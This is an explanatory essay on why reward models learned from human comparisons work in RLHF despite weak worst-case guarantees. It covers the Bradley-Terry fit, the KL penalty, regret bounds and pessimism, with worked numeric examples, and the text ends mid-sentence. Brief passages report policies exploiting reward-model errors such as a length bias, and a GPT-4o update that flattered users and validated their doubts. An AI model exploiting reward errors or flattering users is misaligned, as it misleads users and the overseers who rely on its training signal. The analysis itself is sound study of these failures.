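# Why learning a reward model from human feedback works in practice despite weak worst-case guarantees

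## How a policy is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. People are shown pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer in each. Engineers fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any output, then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Chatbot companies use RLHF to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

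*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning a task from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Much later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time: the system acted and adjusted itself to raise its predicted score, people compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the scoring model kept updating to fit all the comparisons so far.

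The system being trained is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action or response. The model that scores these actions or responses is called the reward model. Its score is a proxy for the true reward, which would reflect what people want but which nobody can observe directly.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages usually followed for language models. Developers start from a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on good example answers. The resulting model, called the reference policy, writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human labelers mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to the labels, often starting from a copy of the same network with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses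 score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### Fitting the reward model

A comparison says which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the chance that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to

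$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues note that this resembles the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

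Fitting is by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Write $y_w$ for the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The learned reward is then

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice. If the model scores one response 2 points above another, the loss is 0.13 when the labeler agrees and 2.13 when the labeler disagrees, so confident mistakes influence the fit most.

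Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and labelers prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 reproduce both figures, but they also imply that labelers will prefer C to A 88% of the time, which may not be true of real people. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to include a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a single score cannot represent fatigue, differences in expertise or disagreement about values.

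Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would fit the same labels equally well. The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. This is harmless for training because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, two reward functions that differ only by such constants have the same optimal policy. But raw scores can be used only to compare responses to the same prompt, not to judge whether a response is good. A sensible measure of reward error must therefore compare differences between rewards for the same prompt, since a model's constants can be far off without making it any worse.

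### Maximising the learned reward

The last stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat in units of reward.

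This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for $\hat r$ and substitute it into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})$. The policy appears only in the second part, which is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\hat r}$.

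Return to the three responses, and let the reference policy produce A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. With $\beta=1$ the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1=2.72$ and $e^2=7.39$. The products are 0.50, 1.09 and 0.74, which sum to 2.33, and dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities. Other values of $\beta$ work the same way:

| Response | Reference policy | Learned reward | Policy at β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
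|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy has an average learned reward of 1.10 and a divergence of 0.26 nats, for a net value of 0.84. The reference policy has no divergence, but its net value is only 0.60. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2 but has a divergence of 2.30 nats, for a net value of $-0.30$. As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches the reference policy, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the response with the highest learned reward. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the policy, because all three products would be multiplied by the same factor, which the division cancels.

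Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it, then fit that policy directly to the comparisons. $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits a reward function implicitly, using the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same penalty.

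### One step or many

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning has standard terms for such sequences. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, the number of steps is the horizon, $H$, and the sum of the rewards along the way is the return. For a walking robot, the state might be the position and speed of its limbs, and the action a set of forces at the joints. For a language model, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is added to the end to form the new state.

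One can also treat the whole response as one action, so that $H=1$ and there is nothing to plan. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. For a language model answering a single prompt, this view and the token-by-token view describe the same behaviour, because the model alone chooses each token, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the response. The trajectory of a robot on slippery ground can't be treated as a single action, because the robot's policy picks the actions but not where they lead.

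With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the one-step view has a single choice among roughly $10^{470}$ actions, while the token-level view has 100 successive choices among 50,000. What a theorem's quantities measure depends on what counts as an action, so it matters which view the theorem takes.

Rafailov and colleagues point out a mismatch in the usual pipeline. Developers fit the reward model as though the whole response were one action, and its score arrives only at the final token, but PPO then estimates values and makes updates token by token. The KL penalty can be divided among the tokens because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts PPO, which calculates a separate credit for each token, with newer algorithms that often give every token in a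 response the same credit. Some theorists go further and assign the reward itself to individual tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), for example, replaces the score for the whole response in the Bradley-Terry formula with token-wise rewards, much as Christiano's group had summed predicted rewards over the steps of a video clip.

### Regret and where it comes from

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average learned reward. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi^*$ a benchmark policy. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, the amount by which its average true reward falls short of the benchmark's.

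A bound means little unless the reader knows its benchmark, and benchmarks differ between papers. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, compare the learned policy with the best possible policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, allow any policy as the comparator, but their guarantee weakens as the data represent that policy less well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, subtract the KL penalty from the value of both the learned policy and the comparator when they use the Bradley-Terry model, so the target is the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference policy.

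Whatever the benchmark, adding and subtracting the learned rewards of both policies splits the regret into three brackets:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Suppose that $\hat\pi$ is optimal under the learned reward. Then no policy has a higher $\hat J$, the middle bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves

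$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underestimate of the benchmark}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of the learned policy}}.$$

A learned policy can do worse than the benchmark policy only if the reward model scores the benchmark too low or the learned policy too high. In a problem with many steps, each of these scoring errors is a sum of the reward model's errors along the trajectories of the policy being scored.

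The inequality assumes that training reaches the optimum; if it stops short, the shortfall in learned reward is added to the bound. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised objective but regret counts only true reward, the bound also gains a term $\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, because the penalty can keep $\hat\pi$ from moving as far from the reference policy as $\pi^*$. When regret includes the penalty for both policies, as in Wu and colleagues' definition, the penalties cancel and the inequality holds as written. The arbitrary constants also cancel, since raising every learned reward for a prompt by the same amount reduces the underestimate by as much as it increases the overestimate. Huang and colleagues measure both policies' rewards relative to the reference policy's, so that each part is meaningful on its own.

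The reference policy produces C only one time in ten, so few comparisons involve it, and a few lucky wins could inflate its score. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Without a penalty, the learned policy always answers C and the best policy always answers B, so the regret is 1. The reward model overestimates C by 2 and scores B correctly, so the inequality bounds the regret by 2. With the penalty, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 raises the average learned reward from 1.10 to 1.56 to 1.93, while the average true reward falls from 0.47 to 0.33 to 0.07. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.40.

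### Why the overestimate is the dangerous part

The two errors differ in how they depend on the data. The best policy is determined by the task, regardless of which comparisons the labelers made, so the reward model's error on it is an ordinary estimation error, as likely to help as to hurt if the estimates are unbiased. The learned policy depends on the same data as the errors do. Training selected it for scoring high, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

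Jin and colleagues isolate the effect in a problem with one step, no prompt, and direct noisy measurements of reward instead of comparisons. Suppose every action has a true reward of zero, and we estimate each action's reward by averaging a few measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, and so is the estimated value of any policy fixed in advance. But if we pick the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average with ten actions measured once each, and by about 2.5 with a hundred.

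Uneven data make the problem worse. If we measure nine of the ten actions a hundred times each and the tenth only once, the tenth gets the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when it does, that estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favors the action with the least data. A reward model's errors are not independent like these, since similar responses get similar scores, but the choice depends on the errors in the same way.

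Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it is related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Accuracy on the training data does not prevent it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can systematically exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model and produce a policy whose predicted value is well above its true value. Yet *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that estimate a policy's value from a fitted model and found that 47% of them defended the estimate by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

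RLHF adds a second difficulty to selection. In the basic pipeline, people compare only responses that the reference policy wrote, so the reward model's accuracy is established only for responses of that kind. Training then moves the policy towards responses that the reference policy seldom or never produced, where there are no human comparisons to check the reward model's scores against.

On this analysis, RLHF should be fragile. It fits a reward function to a limited number of noisy choices, under an assumption about human judgement that is at best roughly true, and then searches a vast space for whatever that function scores highest. A worst-case guarantee would have to bound the reward model's error on a policy that is unknown when the labels are collected and that training selects partly because of those errors. The guarantees proved so far are weak, and in late 2025 Wu and colleagues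 still described the theoretical understanding of RLHF as limited. Yet the procedure has repeatedly trained useful systems from modest sets of comparisons, with reward models known to be imperfect. Either real problems differ from the worst case in some way that the theorems leave out, or the theorems bound the wrong quantity.

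## What has been achieved with imperfect reward models

In most uses of RLHF, nobody can check the learned reward against the true one. Video games and simulated robots are an exception, because the game score or the simulator's built-in reward can serve as the true reward. Christiano and colleagues hid that reward from the learning system and used it only to evaluate performance. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward.

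Christiano's group trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 human comparisons per task. Most comparisons came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent three to five seconds on each pair. The resulting policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. When a program that knew the true reward supplied 1,400 labels instead, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The group suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

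Training with 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results across seven Atari games. Human feedback beat the standard algorithm at Enduro, a driving game, because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. At Q\*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The labels covered about 0.1% of the system's interactions, according to Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract. Five thousand labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

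*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons that took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Labelers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred to the human ones 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The team did not have the resources to spend the same labor on better example summaries, so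 the experiment does not show whether comparisons are the best use of labelers' time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to a wide range of instructions and produced InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, so the data held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as separate examples. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

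Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was not trained on feedback. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. These figures overstate what the reward model contributed, because InstructGPT had first learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the example answers.

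### Preference-trained reward models since 2025

Developers now reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. They use reward models trained on preferences for more open-ended tasks. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists reward modelling as a separate stage, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 122 Elo points over its predecessor on LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 67% of votes. Google also improved the data, the algorithms and the underlying model, so it is unclear how much the reward model contributed.

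For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives scores. The training data included some public LMArena votes, synthetic safety examples and HelpSteer3, a set of human judgements with 40,500 examples according to *RRC* (2026). Nvidia reused this mixture for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it collected new preference data and scored every response against a fixed answer from another company's model.

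Others use even fewer labels of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected none for this stage and instead trained against a downloaded open reward model on 75,815 prompts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandoned reward models that output a single number and uses the policy itself to grade responses to hard-to-verify tasks against written rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations.

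Some of these recipes correct the learned reward by hand because their developers did not trust it to determine how long an answer should be. The Rufus-Air developers subtracted a length penalty. Nvidia adjusted its scores for length and added a bonus for concise, good-quality answers, to stop responses from growing rapidly.

### How often the reward models are wrong

People disagree about which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and labelers agreed with researchers on 77%. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter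 reward model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers matched each other (66.9%).

InstructGPT's reward model agreed with labelers on 72.4% of comparisons, but some of its disagreements reflect noise in the labels, which even the true reward function could not predict. Agreement among labelers, which was 72.6%, gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that each labeler independently picks the more popular response in a pair with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while a model that always names the more popular response is right with probability $p$. If $p$ is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement implies $p=0.84$, and a perfect model would score 84%. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would score only 72.6%. With a score of 72.4%, InstructGPT's reward model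 could therefore have been almost perfect or could have got many clear cases wrong.

More data would have raised these figures only slowly. In Stiennon's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. If each doubling of the data kept adding 1.1 points, a gain of ten points would take more than 30 million comparisons.

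When one summary in a pair is clearly better, a reward model's mistakes can be told apart from noise in the human labels. Stiennon et al. swapped the roles of the people mentioned in human-written summaries, and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84% of the time. But when the edits also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. This bias toward longer summaries is systematic, so a policy can exploit it by writing longer ones.

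Later benchmarks contain only pairs or groups of responses with a known answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives reward models one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1%, but on prompts with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter u, it picked the compliant response only 66% of the time. The reward model behind Rufus-Air scored 78.4% overall.

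These scores run about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes as close to saturation. Another test, RM-Bench, measures whether a reward model can tell good content from attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many models. One well-known reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 89% on the easy part but 42% on the hard part, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style and random guessing would score 50%. The best of a newer series reached 93.5% on the hard part with only 8 billion parameters, so some of these errors can be fixed.

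### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. This involves no training, so the chosen response is always one the language model could already produce. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked, as measured by tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills.

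Results differed when the reward models were used for training. Malik's team used PPO to train the same starting policy with 17 of them. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a policy trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The least accurate reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark accuracy anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

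High accuracy did not guarantee a good result either. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. In these cases, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the policy. Malik's team concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Other research they cite suggests that it also matters how widely a reward model's scores vary among the policy's responses to a prompt.

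*R-Align* (2026) trained a policy with each of two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed. Neither the learned reward nor the reward models' benchmark scores showed which policy was failing.

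Among strong reward models, it is unclear whether those with higher benchmark scores train better or worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduced a test of whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reported a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the paper ranked six reward models. With only six, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

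Which reward model produces the better policy can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a judge that had received extra training with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size. When both judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained with the first judge peaked at 803 Elo points, on a scale meant to reflect true quality. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge.

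These experiments weaken the simplest explanation of RLHF's success, that reward models are accurate enough for their errors not to matter. Moderately accurate reward models have worked as well as more accurate ones, and two with equal accuracy scores have led to opposite results. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't measure which errors the policy will encounter or how far training will push the policy toward them.

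### Improving on a baseline and approaching the best policy

Most of the successes above are improvements over a baseline: the original GPT-3, a model trained on example answers, or an earlier product. The gain over the reference policy, $J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can be large even when the regret is also large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the difference in reward were the same on every prompt, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 would correspond to a gain of 1.7 units of reward, and its 73% win rate over the model trained on example answers to a gain of 1.0. Neither number measures how much better the best possible policy would be. Ouyang et al. observed that InstructGPT still made up facts, gave long hedging answers to simple questions and missed false premises in instructions, so a better policy was clearly possible.

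In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly ranks C above B. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy still beats the reference policy by 0.07 in true reward, which would count as a success in a study that compared the two. However, its regret against always answering B is 0.53, more than seven times the gain.

Beating the reference policy in fact asks very little of a reward model if the KL penalty is strong. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is close to $1+\hat r/\beta$. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives, for a single prompt,

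$$J(\pi_{\hat r})\;\approx\;J(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y),\,\hat r(x,y)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when responses with an above-average learned reward also tend to have an above-average true reward. In the example it is 0.16, so the approximation predicts a true reward of 0.43 at $\beta=5$, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. Light enough training therefore improves on the reference policy whenever the learned and true rewards are positively correlated over the reference policy's responses. In the basic pipeline, people compare responses from the reference policy, and a reward model that predicts 70% of their choices will usually meet this condition. Low regret against the best policy is much harder to achieve, because the best policy may often produce responses that are rare in the data.

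Developers also don't have to use the policy that maximises the learned reward. Malik's team, for instance, tried a variety of settings and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Selecting a checkpoint this way uses information from outside the reward model to decide when to stop, and a theorem about the maximiser of $\hat r$ doesn't cover that.

The measurements are average ratings on ordinary prompts. The main evaluation of InstructGPT took prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, but the prompts came from the same service, and most of the judges had also labeled the training data. Labelers who had not done so liked InstructGPT about as much, so it had not just learned one group's preferences. But a bias that most people share, such as a preference for long or confident answers, would raise both the learned reward and the evaluation score.

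OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some testers had sensed that the model was slightly off, but users had rated it well in trials against the old version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the decision to launch to those ratings.

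Part of the gap between theory and practice therefore comes from comparing two different quantities. The theorems are about achieving low regret against a strong benchmark on every problem that fits their assumptions, while the experiments show higher average ratings than a weak baseline on problems that researchers chose. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robot experiments came close to measuring regret. Their benchmark was a policy trained on the true reward, which was not necessarily the best possible policy, but nearly matching it requires far more than a positive correlation on the starting policy's behaviour. The robots began with no useful skills, so training had to change their behaviour a great deal, and 700 comparisons per task were enough to guide it.

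## What the worst-case bounds say and why they are weak

Two groups have proved regret bounds for policies learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow almost any class of reward functions. Both groups derive their regret bounds from how well a reward function predicts labelers' choices.

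### From predicted choices to regret

Suppose labelers make $N$ comparisons, and the developer considers $M$ candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward $r^\star$. A candidate that predicts choices badly will usually give the recorded labels a lower likelihood than $r^\star$ does. Adding candidates makes it likelier that a bad one fits well by luck, but only the logarithm of $M$ matters. Write $p_r$ for the chance, according to candidate $r$, that the first response in a pair wins. Zhan and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one satisfies

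$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(p_r-p_{r^\star})^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{c\,\log(M/\delta)}{N},$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. For an infinite class, such as the functions a neural network can represent, $M$ becomes the number of narrow bands needed to enclose all the predictions the class can make. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\log M$ is roughly $d$ times a logarithmic factor.

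Stiennon's team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. With that many comparisons, if the logarithm is 100 and the constant is 1, the typical error in a predicted probability is at most $\sqrt{100/64{,}832}$, or about 4 percentage points. This would be a good guarantee if the proof needed no further steps.

Regret depends on rewards, however, so the next step converts errors in probability into errors in reward differences. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. When two responses have equal rewards, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of winning corresponds to a change of 0.004 in the reward gap. When the gap is 5 and the better response wins 99.3% of the time, the same change in probability corresponds to about 0.15. If all rewards lie within a range of $R$, the worst conversion rate is one divided by the slope of the curve at a gap of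 $R$:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma'(R)}=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}.$$

For $R=5$ this curvature factor is about 150. An error of 4 percentage points could therefore correspond to an error of 5.9 in the difference between two rewards, which is more than the whole range.

The last step carries the error from the data to the target policy, the one that the learned policy must compete with. Let $e_r$ be the error of candidate $r$ on the difference in reward between two responses. Coverage, written $C$, compares the average error when the target policy's responses are set against the reference policy's with the typical error on the data:

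$$C=\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e_r^2]}}.$$

(If this is negative, $C$ is zero.) When the compared responses come from the reference policy, $C^2$ is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces response C one time in ten, so the ratio is 10 for a policy that always produces response C. With $C^2=10$, the error of 5.9 grows to 18.7. Regret cannot exceed 5 when rewards lie within a range of 5, so the bound rules nothing out.

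### Pessimism

This argument bounds the error on a target policy chosen in advance, but not how much the learned policy's reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues use an example with four actions to show that this overestimate can make the plain method fail. That method fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward.

Each action in their example has two features that matter, with true weights of $-1$ on the first and $0.1$ on the second. Labelers compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ once and $a_1$ with $a_2$ every other time. The last column below gives the approximate learned rewards for a large dataset in which $a_2$ happens to win its single comparison with $a_3$.

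| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| $a_2$ | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| $a_3$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ determine the second weight accurately, because the two actions differ only in the second feature. The first weight depends on a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although $a_2$ is worse, it has a 27% chance of winning, and if it wins, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the limits on the weights allow. The policy then picks $a_1$ instead of $a_4$ and has a regret of 1. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for a dataset of any size.

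The developer can fix this with pessimism, which means keeping every reward function consistent with the data, scoring each policy by the least favourable of them, and choosing the policy with the highest score. In the example, the first weight could still be very low, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ get poor scores. The gap between $a_4$ and $a_3$ depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well even though no labeler saw $a_4$. The regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

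With high probability, the true reward function is among those the developer keeps, so a policy's pessimistic score can't exceed its true value. The remaining error is how much the score underestimates the target policy, which depends on how well the data cover that policy. The data therefore need to cover only the target policy, whereas a guarantee without pessimism needs data on every policy that training might choose. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret of ordinary RLHF without pessimism, and the coverage term in its bound depends on the combination of features that the data represent worst.

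The four-action example relies on an extreme imbalance, since the dataset contains only one comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$, however large it grows. If even 1% of the comparisons went to that pair, the plain method would also find the best action eventually. So the example proves that the plain method can fail despite good data on the best policy, but not that it usually fails.

Zhan and colleagues turn pessimism into an algorithm for general reward functions. It finds the best-fitting reward function, keeps all those whose log-likelihood is within a set distance of the best, and then returns

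$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\ \text{kept}}\;\big(J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)\big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the average reward of $\pi$ according to $r$. The reference policy's reward is subtracted because comparisons reveal only differences. This also gives a useful guarantee almost for free. The reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy scores at least zero under the least favourable one, and therefore under the true one too. If the true reward function is among those kept, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy, however small the dataset.

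Standard RLHF does not include this search over reward functions, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the search is computationally hard in general. They suggest an approximation that trains a policy and a reward function against each other and penalizes the reward function for fitting the labels badly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, has a similar effect because it keeps the policy in regions covered by the data.

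### The bound in numbers

Zhan and colleagues' main theorem combines the three steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy satisfies

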